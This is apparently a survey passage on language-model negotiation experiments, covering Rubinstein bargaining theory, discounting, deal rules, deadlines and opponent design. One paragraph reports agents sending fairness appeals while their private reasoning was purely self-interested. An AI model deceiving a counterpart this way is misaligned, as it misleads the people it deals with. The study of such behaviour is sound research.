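A unit that costs $30 to make and retails for $60 breaks even if it has a 50% chance of selling. The best order is therefore the average demand, which is 80 units for a high-demand buyer and 40 for a low-demand one. These orders create surpluses of about $2,161 and $961, respectively. If the high-demand buyer orders 60 units instead, the surplus falls to about $1,795, or 83% of the maximum, regardless of the payment.

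Both sides can thus profit from a deal that creates less surplus than it could. When Liang and Xu's nine models negotiated with copies of themselves, they missed 4.6% of the possible surplus. Of this, 2.9 percentage points came from poorly chosen quantities, 1.1 from failed negotiations, and 0.6 from deals in which one side lost money. On average, high-demand buyers ordered 74.3 units, which was somewhat too few, and low-demand buyers ordered 41.0.

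### Rubinstein's split

Discounting gives both sides a reason to settle, and the side with the lower discount factor has a stronger one. Rubinstein's model of alternating offers shows how this should affect the division of the surplus when the buyer and seller know each other's limits and discount factors and can bargain for as long as they like.

Let *x* be the share of the surplus that the buyer keeps when it makes the offer, and *y* the share that the seller keeps when it does. Write *δ*ᵦ for the buyer's discount factor and *δ*ₛ for the seller's. A buyer that rejects an offer can make its own one round later, so rejecting is worth *δ*ᵦ*x* to it now. The seller has no reason to offer more than that, and the buyer has no reason to accept less. The same argument applies to the buyer's offers, which gives two equations:

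- *y* = 1 − *δ*ᵦ*x*
- *x* = 1 − *δ*ₛ*y*

Substituting the first into the second gives *x* = 1 − *δ*ₛ + *δ*ᵦ*δ*ₛ*x*, and therefore:

- *x* = (1 − *δ*ₛ) / (1 − *δ*ᵦ*δ*ₛ)
- *y* = (1 − *δ*ᵦ) / (1 − *δ*ᵦ*δ*ₛ)

With discount factors of 0.4 for the buyer and 0.9 for the seller, a seller who opens gets 0.6/0.64, or about 94%, and a buyer who opens gets 0.1/0.64, or about 16%. For the camera, the price would be $97.50 if the seller opens and $93.75 if the buyer does. In both cases the other side accepts at once, so the discount factors matter only because each side knows how much the other would lose by waiting.

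If both sides have the same factor *δ*, the opener gets 1/(1 + *δ*), as *Information Bargaining* (2025) notes in its summary of the theorem. That is 52.6% for a factor of 0.9 and 66.7% for a factor of 0.5. If neither side discounts, the general formulas become 0/0 and the theory does not predict a particular split.

Liang and Xu's prompts include a simplified version of this result, that "the proposer gets a larger share of surplus than the responder". This is misleading when a buyer with a discount factor of 0.4 faces a seller with one of 0.9. The buyer gets more by proposing than by responding, but in theory still gets only 16% of the surplus as proposer.

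The size of the surplus doesn't appear in Rubinstein's formulas, so increasing it shouldn't change the shares. *GLEE* (2024), a collection of economic games for language models that includes Rubinstein's, points out that the amount may still matter to people and language models. Liang and Xu tested this with OpenAI's models by doubling the retail price to 120, which tripled the margin on each unit. The buyer's share hardly changed with GPT-5.2 (from 37.9% to 40.7%), but rose from 41.9% to 50.4% with GPT-5-mini and from 39.8% to 67.1% with GPT-4o-mini.

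The model also shows why an outside option differs from a change to the limit. If the camera's buyer and seller are both very patient, they split the $40 surplus about evenly, at a price near $80. A shop that sells the camera for $90 doesn't help the buyer, who would gain $10 by leaving and about $20 by staying, so a threat to leave isn't credible. But a scoring program that lowers the buyer's limit to $90 will calculate a surplus of $30 and an even price of $75. A buyer that pays $80 then appears to have taken only a third of the surplus, although the model predicts about that price. Liang and Xu set the outside options to zero to keep such threats from affecting their results.

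### What the models lost by waiting

Liang and Xu use as their benchmark a version of Rubinstein's game that Qi Feng and colleagues published in 2015, in which only the buyer knows its demand. Ideal traders in this game settle in 1.25 rounds on average. They agree in the first round unless the seller makes the first offer to a low-demand buyer. In that case, the buyer makes a counteroffer and they settle in the second round.

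The language models took an average of 2.98 rounds. They realised 95.4% of the possible surplus before discounting and 66.2% after it, while ideal traders would have kept 96.4%. The table shows the four combinations of discount factors.

| Buyer's factor | Seller's factor | Rounds | Surplus realised before discounting | After discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.39 | 95.2% | 74.7% |
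| 0.7 | 0.9 | 3.09 | 96.1% | 63.8% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.63 | 95.0% | 61.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.82 | 95.5% | 65.3% |

The models did settle sooner when waiting cost more, but not by enough to offset the higher cost.

When the two factors differ, the low figures reflect how the sides divide the surplus as well as how long they take to agree. Suppose the camera sells in the third round, with a factor of 0.4 for the buyer and 0.9 for the seller. At $85, the buyer's 15 shrinks to 2.40 and the seller's 25 to 20.25, for a total of 22.65. At $95, the total is 0.80 + 28.35 = 29.15. A late deal therefore scores better if the more patient side gets most of the surplus, and models that divide it more evenly lose points. In the first row of the table, both factors are the same, so the split has no effect on the total, and the loss from discounting was 20.5 percentage points.

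Discounting also removed the advantage of the stronger models. Before discounting, each company's top model realised 98.9% of the surplus on average and the weakest tier 91.0%. After discounting, the averages were 65.3% and 65.4%. Qwen3-Max fell from 98.7% to 50.8%, the lowest of all nine models, because it took 3.75 rounds on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and cheaper model, also realised 98.7% before discounting, but it took only 2.45 rounds and kept 79.3%. Letting a model reason for longer before each message can shorten the negotiation. GPT-5.2 needed 2.95 rounds at its lowest reasoning setting and 2.53 at its highest, which raised its discounted figure from 70.7% to 78.5%.

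These losses don't represent money that a company would lose in practice. A round of messages between two language models takes seconds, and few contracts lose 10% of their value in that time, let alone 60%. Liang and Xu describe the discounted figures as a stress test.

### Patience and the division of the surplus

The table compares the buyer's theoretical share, calculated from Rubinstein's formulas, with the average share that the buyers in Liang and Xu's simulation obtained.

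| Buyer's factor | Seller's factor | Theory, buyer opens | Theory, seller opens | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 52.6% | 47.4% | 51.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 27.0% | 18.9% | 51.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 15.6% | 6.3% | 40.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 93.8% | 84.4% | 70.9% |

The benchmark with private demand gives similar predictions, about 13% for the third row and 91% for the fourth. When one side was very impatient, the models moved in the predicted direction but stayed much closer to an even split than predicted. Lowering the buyer's factor from 0.9 to 0.7 should have cut the buyer's share by more than half, but it made almost no difference.

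The benchmark is less precise than it appears, because Rubinstein's game has no last round and the agents' game had a known limit of ten. With a discount factor of 0.9 for both sides, that limit reduces the opener's theoretical share from 52.6% to 34.3%, since the other side would make the final offer. Averaging runs where the buyer opens with runs where the seller opens removes most of this discrepancy.

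Liang and Xu report that announced patience accounts for 90% of the variation in the buyer's share that their design explains. The four factors in the calculation (patience, the model's tier, the level of demand and who opens) together explain only 15.4% of the variation between negotiations, and patience alone explains 13.8%.

The calculation also leaves out which company made the model. In self-play, the buyer's average share was 37.9% with GPT-5.2 and 91.4% with Qwen3-Max, two models that Liang and Xu place in the same tier. The variance across the nine models' averages is about twice the variance across the four patience settings, so the choice of model seems to affect the division more than the discount factors do.

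### Real patience and prompted patience

When people bargain for themselves, one discount factor describes both how much they lose by waiting and how they bargain. The two can differ when a company uses a language model to bargain for it. Liang and Xu use *economic patience* for how much the company actually loses by waiting, and *strategic patience* for the discount factor it writes into the agent's prompt. A company that loses little by waiting could still instruct its agent to act as if time were short, or the reverse.

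To find the best instruction, they gave one side a prompted factor of 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4 and kept the other side at 0.9. They then recalculated the first side's payoffs using the company's real factor. The table shows which prompted factor earned each model the most on average.

| Real factor | Role | Best factor to put in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Seller | 0.9 for all nine models |
| 0.9 | Buyer | 0.9 for GPT-5.2 and the three Gemini models, 0.4 for Qwen3-Max, 0.7 for the other four |
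| 0.7 | Seller | 0.7 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, 0.9 for the other seven |
| 0.7 | Buyer | 0.9 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Max, 0.4 for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, 0.7 for the other four |

Sellers generally did best when their prompt used the most patient setting, even if their company was less patient. No such rule works for buyers. When waiting cost the company little, five of the nine models earned more as buyers if their prompt exaggerated the cost.

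This seems odd because Rubinstein's model rewards patience, but the earlier averages may explain it. Buyers with a prompted factor of 0.7 got the same share as those with 0.9, settled about 0.3 rounds sooner and closed slightly more deals (99.4% against 98.0%). GPT-4o-mini's buyers had the largest gain, 278 payoff units, but they may have gained mainly by making fewer bad deals. When both factors were 0.9, one side lost money in 54.0% of that model's deals, compared with 36.2% across all four settings.

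On average, choosing the best factor for each model and situation added 75 units to a buyer's payoff and 18 to a seller's when the company's real factor was 0.9. These figures are probably too high, because Liang and Xu ran 15 negotiations per setting, picked the best of three settings and measured the gain on the same negotiations. This method can't produce a negative gain, so it would show some gain by chance even if all three settings were equally good. In a separate test, the settings did differ by more than chance would explain.

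A bigger obstacle for a company is that both agents knew the discount factor set in the prompt. In Rubinstein's model, a patient buyer gets a good price because the seller knows the buyer is willing to wait. A real seller can't read the buyer's prompt and may not believe what the buyer says about its patience. Liang and Xu acknowledge that they didn't test undisclosed patience.

### Removing the discount factor

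Companies that use negotiation software don't normally give it a discount factor, so Liang and Xu also ran 540 negotiations without one. They deleted every mention of patience and discounting from the prompts and calculated profits without reducing them for delay. They compared the results with those from negotiations in which both sides had a discount factor of 0.9, again using profits before discounting.

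The models took 4.02 rounds instead of 3.39 and accepted the first offer about half as often (4.3% against 8.5%). The extra rounds didn't make the deals better or worse. The models realised 94.9% of the possible surplus, compared with 95.2%, and the buyer's share rose from 51.5% to 54.1%, a difference that could be chance.

The order of the companies also stayed the same. Buyers took 40.2% with OpenAI's models, 48.6% with Google's and 72.7% with Alibaba's. OpenAI's figure rose from 32.4%, almost entirely because GPT-4o-mini's buyers went from 20.1% to 45.2%. The shares for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini changed by less than two percentage points. The discount factor of 0.9 seems mainly to have prompted the stronger models to hurry.

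### The formula in the prompt and the formula in the score

An agent can act only on the utility function it knows about. The experimenter can grade the outcome with that function or a different one, and change the grading later without rerunning the negotiations. Each outcome in *GLEE*, for example, consists of the number of the round and an undiscounted share, so a researcher can apply any discount factor afterwards.

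Suppose one camera buyer pays $85 in the first round and another pays $80 in the fifth. Without discounting, the second buyer does better, with a utility of 20 against 15, but a discount factor of 0.9 per round reduces its utility to 13.12, below the first buyer's. If the prompt never said that delay reduces utility, the second buyer followed its instructions, and the experimenter is responsible for its lower score.

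The two functions matched in Liang and Xu's main experiment and in the runs without discounting. They differed deliberately in the patience experiment, to test whether an agent with the wrong discount factor could earn more when scored with the right one.

Liang and Xu's round counts allow a rough estimate of what a company would lose by leaving a real cost of delay out of the prompt. At a factor of 0.9, a deal after 3.39 rounds keeps about 78% of its value, and one after 4.02 rounds keeps about 73%. Leaving out the cost of delay would therefore reduce the deal's discounted value by about 6%.

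### Deals that lose money

Liang and Xu tell each agent in its prompt that it cannot accept a deal with a negative profit. The table shows the percentage of completed self-play deals in which one side accepted a loss anyway.

| Tier | Tier average | Individual models |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.0% | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, all 0.0% |
| Middle | 0.6% | GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, 0.0%; Qwen3-32B, 1.7% |
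| Lowest | 19.2% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.9%; Qwen2.5-14B, 20.0%; GPT-4o-mini, 36.2% |

The two worst models are the only ones that don't reason at length before answering. They are also the oldest, so we can't tell from this comparison whether reasoning itself made the difference. Larger models also seem to do better. Within the Qwen3 family, the rate was 5.4% for the 14-billion-parameter model, 1.7% for the 32-billion-parameter model and zero for the much larger Qwen3-Max. But Qwen3-Max was not perfect. When the top models of different companies negotiated with each other, three of the 1,440 deals lost money for one side, and Qwen3-Max was the seller in all three.

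Buyers made 109 of the 138 mistakes. The seller only has to check that the payment covers $30 per unit, while the buyer has to estimate its sales from a probability distribution. One low-demand buyer offered $2,400 for 40 units and explained that this left a small profit margin. Its expected revenue was $2,160.63, so it could expect to lose about $239. Some sellers also got their easier calculation wrong. One offered 45 units for $900 and said that the price covered its costs, which were $1,350.

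GPT-4o-mini buyers did much better when the prompt stated their spending limit. In Zhu and colleagues' simulation, where the prompt gave the budget as a number, they overspent in only 0.36% of negotiations. In Liang and Xu's, where they had to calculate the most they could afford, they accepted a loss in 33.9% of deals. The tasks differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that the model is better at following a stated limit than at calculating one.

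Stating the limit directly may therefore make weaker models more reliable. In *Haggling with a Bot* (2026), Yang Chen and Rihuan Huang studied negotiations between human retailers and language-model suppliers. According to Liang and Xu, the models reproduced many of the patterns found between people, but behaved stably only when given explicit guidance about their *reservation profit*, the lowest profit they should accept. Liang and Xu left out such guidance to test the models on their own, but a company negotiating a real contract has no reason to do so. The low-demand buyer's software, for example, could calculate that 40 units are worth at most $2,160 and prevent the agent from agreeing to pay more.

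## Offers, acceptances and stop conditions

A simulation program has to recognise which prices are offers and when a negotiation is over. Suppose the camera's seller writes that similar cameras go for $95, that it turned down $80 from another buyer last week, and that it might accept $85 if the buyer can collect today. Only the $85 could be an offer, and even then a conditional one. If the buyer replies "Sounds good", the program must decide whether the camera has sold and at what price. The seller's share of the surplus is 50% at $80, 62.5% at $85 and 87.5% at $95, so recording the wrong price can change the result as much as switching models.

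### When a number counts as an offer

One solution is to let the agents write freely and have another language model read the conversation, as Zhu and colleagues did with GPT-4o. This keeps the conversation natural, but any misreading affects the results. GPT-4o also judged only the buyer's replies, so when a seller agreed to the buyer's price, the deal apparently didn't close until the buyer confirmed.

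Bergemann and colleagues consider this kind of reading too unreliable for large experiments and for training, so their agents make and answer offers through tool calls. Besides using the commands already described, an agent can look up past market prices or wait for the other side. Each agent can use at most three commands per turn. In the camera negotiation, the buyer might send a message about a scratch on the lens, offer $80 and wait. The seller could reject the $80, offer $85 and wait, and the buyer could accept. If an agent writes in a message that $82 is its final price but formally offers $85, only the $85 counts.

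Liu and colleagues instead use marked prices and a set closing phrase. In one of their printed negotiations, two GPT-5.2 agents haggle over a winter jacket. The buyer offers $120, $130, $132 and $133, and the seller asks for $140, $135, $134 and $133. The seller adds the closing phrase to its last message, and the jacket sells for $133. Every message needs a price, so an agent can't ask a question about the jacket without also making an offer, although it can repeat its previous offer.

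A third method is a form with separate fields. In Liang and Xu's supply-contract simulation, the proposing agent enters a quantity, a payment and a message. The other agent enters "accept" or "reject" and a message, and the two swap roles after a rejection. The terms of a deal are therefore those of the last proposal, but Liang and Xu used GPT-4o-mini to extract them from the whole conversation. They copied the last proposal only as a fallback, which they needed for two deals in the sample they checked.

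For that check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted the terms again from 300 negotiations: the two fallback deals, 24 negotiations that had ended without agreement, and 274 randomly chosen deals. The two models always agreed on whether there was a deal, and their quantities differed by at most half a unit. They disagreed on one payment, because a GPT-4o-mini agent had entered the price per unit instead of the total. A search of all the negotiations found the four contracts with this error that were mentioned earlier. Correcting them changed the overall surplus shares by at most 0.2 percentage points.

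The error came from the negotiating agent, so a better extractor wouldn't have prevented it. With a fixed field, the program always finds a number, but the agent can still enter the wrong one. If an agent means to sell 40 units at $45 each but enters 45 as the total payment, the program records a loss of $1,155 for the seller instead of a profit of $600.

A field's meaning can also be unclear. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), agents negotiating over a house fill in a message, their current offer and a true-or-false field for whether they believe an acceptable deal has been reached. Suppose the seller's last offer was $234,000, and the buyer enters $230,000 and "true". This could mean that the buyer accepts $234,000 or that it believes the seller has accepted $230,000. A field that records an action, such as accepting the other side's last offer, avoids this problem.

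### Taking turns or naming prices together

Most of these simulations use alternating offers, in which one side names a price and the other accepts it or replies with its own. Miceli-Barone and colleagues instead have the buyer and seller name prices simultaneously, and they trade at the midpoint once the bid reaches the ask.

In the earlier example of this rule, a bid of $90 and an ask of $80 sell the camera for $85, which gives the buyer a gain of $15 and the seller a gain of $25. The buyer could have done better by *shading* its bid, which means naming a price below what it is willing to pay:

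| Buyer's bid | Seller's ask | Price | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | $80 | $85 | $15 | $25 |
| $84 | $80 | $82 | $18 | $22 |
| $80 | $80 | $80 | $20 | $20 |
| $79 | $80 | No trade | $0 | $0 |
| $84 | $86 | No trade | $0 | $0 |

Each dollar the buyer takes off its bid saves it 50 cents, until the bid falls below the ask and the trade fails. The seller has the same reason to raise its ask. In the last row, the buyer has lowered its bid by $6 and the seller has raised its ask by $6, so they miss a trade worth $40.

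In a game with several rounds, failing to trade before the last round doesn't hurt the agents unless delay reduces their payoffs. Miceli-Barone and colleagues allow six rounds and don't discount payoffs, so their agents can safely start far apart. Claude Opus 4.7 took an average of 4.6 to 4.8 rounds to reach a deal, depending on the information condition, while GPT-5.5 took about 4.6 and the small Qwen3.5-9B took 2.3 to 2.8. When neither side knew the other's limit, Claude Opus averaged 4.83 rounds, so at least two in five of its deals must have taken five or six rounds. Ending the game after four rounds would have prevented those deals unless the agents had conceded faster.

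Shading works differently with alternating offers because the accepted offer sets the price. If the buyer offers $90 and the seller accepts, the buyer pays $90, even if the seller was about to ask for $80. Each dollar the buyer adds to an accepted offer therefore raises the price by a dollar, twice as much as under the midpoint rule. But if the seller speaks first and asks for $80, the buyer can take that price. If the other side accepts at once, the same two numbers thus lead to a price of $80 or $90, depending on who spoke first, whereas the midpoint rule gives $85 either way.

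Zhang and colleagues restrict alternating offers so that an agent may only move towards the other side. A seller that has asked for $85 can't go back to $90, so a hasty concession is permanent. The restriction also makes it safer for the other side to refuse an offer, since the next one can't be worse.

### How a negotiation ends

The rules for ending a negotiation affect how many deals the agents make, even if their bargaining stays the same.

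| Rule | Used by | Effect on the deal rate |
|---|---|---|
| One side accepts the other's offer | Bergemann and colleagues, Liang and Xu, Zhang and colleagues | Raises it, because one side's agreement is enough, even to a price that loses it money |
| The bid reaches or passes the ask | Miceli-Barone and colleagues | Raises it, because the prices don't have to match and nobody has to accept |
| Both sides name the same price | Liu and colleagues | Lowers it, because a gap of a few cents prevents a deal |
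| One side quits | Bergemann and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues | Lowers it, which is correct only if no deal could benefit both sides |
| The rounds run out | All five, after 6 rounds (Miceli-Barone), 10 (Bergemann, Liang) or 20 (Liu) | Lowers it for agents that concede slowly |
| An agent makes an invalid move | Liu and colleagues | Lowers it for agents that break the rules or the format |

A higher round limit doesn't guarantee more deals, because agents may still fail to converge. The models in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' simulation closed at least 97.5% of their negotiations within six rounds, while one of Liu and colleagues' models closed only 51.4% within 20. These simulations differ in their models and rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the limit.

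Studies also differ in how they record a negotiation that runs out of rounds. Zhu and colleagues count it as a rejection by the buyer. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) sets a limit of ten turns and counts it as a draw. Neither label fits very well, because the agents may have been one concession away from a deal.

Invalid moves were a minor cause of failure with the stronger models. Liu and colleagues list a breach of the feasibility rules as a reason to end a negotiation. Llama-3.1-8B proposed prices outside the acceptable range in 10.8% of its tasks, but Liu and colleagues attribute all the failed negotiations to timeouts, so these prices don't seem to have ended any on their own. Zhang and colleagues report serious violations separately from deals, which distinguishes poor bargaining from invalid moves. These violations are prices outside the permitted range, breaches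 of the agent's own limit and invalid actions. Seven of their 13 models had none in 1,800 episodes, and the highest rate was 2.06%, for Qwen3.6-Plus.

### Timeouts and near misses

Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 reached a deal in all 111 of Liu and colleagues' tasks. The two small models often ran out of rounds:

| | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts, all 111 tasks | 23 (20.7%) | 54 (48.6%) |
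| Timeouts, 13 tasks with one buyer, one seller and one product | 4 (30.8%) | 7 (53.8%) |
| Failures in which the two prices came within 5 units | 10 (43.5%) | 25 (46.3%) |
| Average rounds, all tasks | 7.8 | 15.0 |

Liu and colleagues measured near misses by the smallest gap between the buyer's and seller's prices in each failed negotiation. In 11 of Llama's failures the gap was at most one unit, and in one it was only 0.12. The products mostly cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, so either side could have closed such a gap at almost no cost. In 19 other Llama failures, the two prices never came within 50 units of each other, and the largest gap was 5,500.

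Liu and colleagues conclude that the small models can roughly identify where a deal is possible but fail to make the last concession. The rules could also be partly responsible, because to close a deal an agent has to copy the other side's price exactly, mark it correctly and use the set phrase. If a buyer wrote "Fine, $133 it is" but left its own marked price at $132, it would have agreed in the ordinary sense, but the program would record a gap of one unit. That gap would also prevent a trade under the midpoint rule, although a buyer that overshot and bid $134 would get the jacket. With an explicit command to accept, the agent wouldn't have to copy a number.

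The averages suggest that the two models failed in different ways. If a timeout counts as 20 rounds, Qwen3-14B's successful negotiations took about 4.6 rounds on average, and Llama's took about 10.3. Qwen was nearly as fast as the large models when it closed a deal, so more rounds would probably not have helped it much. A limit of 10 rounds instead of 20 would have prevented many of Llama's deals.

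An experimenter could rescore the failed negotiations to see which failed because of poor bargaining and which because of strict rules. If the program treated any gap between offers of less than 1% of the price as a deal at the midpoint, the remaining failures would be those in which the agents really disagreed.

### Leaving without a deal

Bergemann and colleagues give both agents a command to quit. Liu and colleagues' prompts contain no such option, and every message must include a price. Liang and Xu's agents can reject an offer but can't leave, so a negotiation ends only when one side accepts or the ten rounds are over. All 24 of the self-play negotiations that failed ran to the ten-round limit.

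If the agents can't leave a negotiation, an experimenter can't tell a refusal from a failure to converge. In the camera's no-gains case, a buyer that correctly infers in the second round that no deal is possible must keep naming prices until time runs out, just like a buyer still trying to reach one, and both end with the same result. The first buyer must also keep refusing in every remaining round, which gives it more chances to accept a losing price by mistake.

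An exit option lets the researcher measure this judgement directly. Zhang and colleagues count the share of cases with no gains from trade in which the tested agent itself recognises that no deal is possible and leaves. They found that this share varies widely between models and is largely unrelated to how a model bargains when a deal is possible. For example, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro compromised quickly in ordinary negotiations but held to its limit when there was nothing to gain.

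An agent has to know whether rejecting an offer ends the negotiation. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, "reject" means walking away, while in Liang and Xu's it means asking for another round. A model that used "reject" to ask for another round would abandon good deals in Zhang and colleagues' simulation.

Without an exit, agents also lose the bargaining power that comes from being able to threaten to leave, so the other side can keep making extreme demands at no risk until the last round. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, such demands are risky because the scripted trader can leave. After a few rounds, it may do so, but only if the tested agent's latest offer is beyond the trader's limit, and it becomes more likely to leave as the offer gets worse and time passes. The tested agent therefore loses the deal this way only by asking for too much.

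A disagreement about something other than price can also be a reason to leave. In a case from *PieArena* (2026), a buyer and seller negotiate over a site, and their price limits overlap. But the buyer insists on complete freedom to use the site, while the seller will sell only if the current use continues. No price can settle this, so the agents should recognise the conflict and walk away. *PieArena* uses the case to screen models and keeps only those that end every run without a deal. A program that extracted only the price would count an agreement as a success, because the price would lie between the two limits.

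### Limits in rounds and limits in minutes

Most experimenters set the deadline as a number of rounds, but a company is more likely to give its agent a time limit. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, tested whether language models handle both kinds of deadline equally well. Their agents negotiated a job offer with several terms, such as salary, signing bonus and holiday, so the results may not carry over to a simple sale.

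In the main experiment, two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to negotiate. Each message used up time as if spoken at 150 words a minute, and both agents knew this. In 300 negotiations the agents learned the time limit only at the start, and in another 300 they also saw the remaining seconds before every turn. They reached a deal in 4% of the first group and 32% of the second. When the limit was five to nine messages instead, the same model reached a deal in between 98% and 100% of negotiations, and all five failures occurred because one agent deliberately took its outside option.

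The agents in the first group had no fewer chances to agree than those in the second. They exchanged an average of 6.7 messages before the negotiation ended, in the middle of the range where the same model almost always succeeded. Their offers were also about as good for the two sides combined as the second group's, but the agents didn't accept them in time. Sehgal and colleagues caution that limiting the number of messages also changes the task, since a long message no longer uses up more of the limit than a short one.

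The agents closed even more deals when, instead of the exact number of seconds left, they saw a reminder before each turn that the deadline was approaching and they should act with urgency. The countdown itself may therefore not have been what mattered. The reminder appeared from the beginning, when the deadline was still minutes away. Such an instruction may be risky for a buyer or seller whose counterpart isn't in a hurry, because an agent that rushes from the start could accept a poor price.

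Other models reacted differently to the countdown:

| Model | Time limit stated once | Remaining time before each turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 44.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 31.3% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.3% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 4.0% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 0.0% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 0.0% | 3.0% |

Reasoning made Qwen3-8B much worse because the model wrote about 2,500 tokens (word fragments) of private reasoning before each message and ran out of time after a few turns. In a later set of runs, telling the agents to estimate the elapsed time themselves raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest's deal rate from 1.7% to 35.7% but slightly lowered GPT-5-mini's, from 16.3% to 14.3%.

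The results show that an agent's deal rate under a ten-round limit may be a poor guide to how it would do under a ten-minute limit. These are not the newest models, however, and a simulation can easily tell agents how much time is left. The results also suggest including the time left in every turn's prompt as a simple precaution when deploying an agent.

### Bargaining without words

If agents exchange only numbers, the program doesn't have to interpret sentences. Liang and Xu tested the effect of this by repeating their 2,160 self-play negotiations without messages. The agents could only propose a quantity and a payment, or accept or reject a proposal.

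Removing the messages reduced the deal rate from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the agents realised 92.8% of the possible surplus instead of 95.4%. Negotiations lasted 3.15 rounds on average, up from 2.98. The weaker models were mainly the ones that lost deals. Each company's top model still reached a deal in every negotiation, while the deal rate of the lowest tier fell from 96.8% to 90.6%.

The buyer's average share of the surplus barely moved, from 53.5% to 54.8%, but this average hides changes in opposite directions:

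| Model | Buyer's share with messages | Buyer's share with numbers only | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.8% | 64.1% | +24.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 51.3% | +9.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 40.5% | +2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.3% | 41.7% | −2.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.4% | 45.9% | −5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.9% | 50.2% | −3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.7% | 50.0% | −2.7 |
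| Qwen3-32B | 66.8% | 60.2% | −6.6 |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.4% | 91.0% | −0.4 |

Liang and Xu found statistically significant changes for GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro. They conclude that conversation helps OpenAI's sellers and Google's buyers. The evidence for Gemini 3 Pro is weak (p = 0.033), since one of nine comparisons could easily reach that level by chance. GPT-4o-mini's result is also less certain. Its buyers' share rose by a similar amount when the researchers deleted the discount factor from the prompt, so its division of the surplus may change with almost any alteration to the instructions. The clearest evidence therefore comes from one model per company, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

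GPT-5-mini's negotiations also lengthened from 2.43 to 3.63 rounds without messages. Its buyers may have settled early because the seller's arguments persuaded them, and held out longer when they saw only numbers. An experimenter could test this by removing one side's messages at a time. If the explanation is right, removing only the seller's messages should help the buyer about as much as removing both sides' messages.

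Insincere appeals to fairness don't seem to account for most of the persuasion. Liang and Xu had a language model flag messages that appealed to fairness while the agent's private reasoning was purely self-interested. Among Google's models, sellers sent such messages more often than buyers, by 9.3 percentage points. If the tactic worked, conversation should have favoured Google's sellers, but the buyers did better with messages.

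Most of the differences between companies remained when the agents could exchange only numbers. With or without messages, Qwen3-Max's buyers took about 91% of the surplus and GPT-5.2's took about 40%. These models' shares must therefore depend largely on the prices they propose and accept. A numbers-only test may be enough to compare how some models divide a surplus, but the results for GPT-5-mini show that it can't replace a test with conversation.

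## Choosing the opponent: another model, a fixed model or a scripted trader

An agent's share of the surplus depends on both agents in the negotiation, because both influence the price. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, GPT-4.1 as a buyer took 47.1% of the surplus against DeepSeek-V3 but only 19.6% against o3. Testing it against just one of those sellers would have made it look like either a fairly good buyer or a very poor one.

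### Twenty-five pairings

The table shows the buyer's average share of the surplus for every pairing in the tournament, counting only completed deals.

| Buyer | o3 sells | Gemini 2.5 Pro sells | GPT-4.1 sells | Gemini 2.5 Flash sells | DeepSeek-V3 sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 32.3% | 33.4% | 55.5% | 53.0% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.8% | 36.6% | 49.9% | 50.6% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22.5% | 26.5% | 40.4% | 37.3% | 48.5% |
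| GPT-4.1 | 19.6% | 23.4% | 38.9% | 41.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6% | 16.8% | 26.8% | 29.8% | 36.5% |

The buyers' shares range from 11.6% to 61.8%. The estimate applied earlier to a few of these pairings starts with the average buyer's share, adds the buyer's strength (its lead over the average buyer) and subtracts the seller's strength (its lead over the average seller). It comes within about four percentage points of all 25 results and accounts for about 98% of their variation. The opponent therefore has a large effect on a buyer's score but little effect on its rank. Whichever model sells, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro take the two highest shares and Gemini 2.5 Flash takes the lowest.

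Two copies of o3 closed 99.3% of their possible deals, even though o3 is a hard bargainer. The lowest deal rate was 83.0%, when Gemini 2.5 Flash bought from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### What each design can measure

Self-play is a poor way to rank buyers, because a model's strength as a seller offsets its strength as a buyer. DeepSeek-V3 ranked first of the five buyers in self-play at 48.5% and o3 ranked fourth at 32.3%, but o3 was the best buyer in the full tournament.

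With a single fixed opponent, every tested buyer faces the same selling strength. Bergemann and colleagues tested two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, as buyers before any training on the game. They scored 22.4% and 23.3% against GPT-4.1, and 11.2% and 13.0% against o3-mini. Qwen3-14B scored higher against both opponents, but both models' scores were lower by almost half against o3-mini, so scores from studies with different fixed opponents aren't comparable.

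In a *round robin*, every model plays every other model in both roles, which shows how strong each model is and whether particular pairs produce unusual results. This becomes expensive as models are added, since five models make 25 pairings if each also plays itself, and 13 would make 169. Each model's strength is also measured relative to the others, so adding a strong model lowers the measured strength of the rest.

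| Opponent | What the experimenter can measure | Pairings for *n* models |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the tested model | Buying strength minus selling strength | *n* |
| One fixed model | Each model's strength in each role, relative to the others | 2*n* |
| Every model in the field | The same, plus effects of particular pairs | *n*² |
| A scripted trader | Strength in each role, plus the distance from the best play against that script | 2*n* |

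### Sellers that lose money to one buyer

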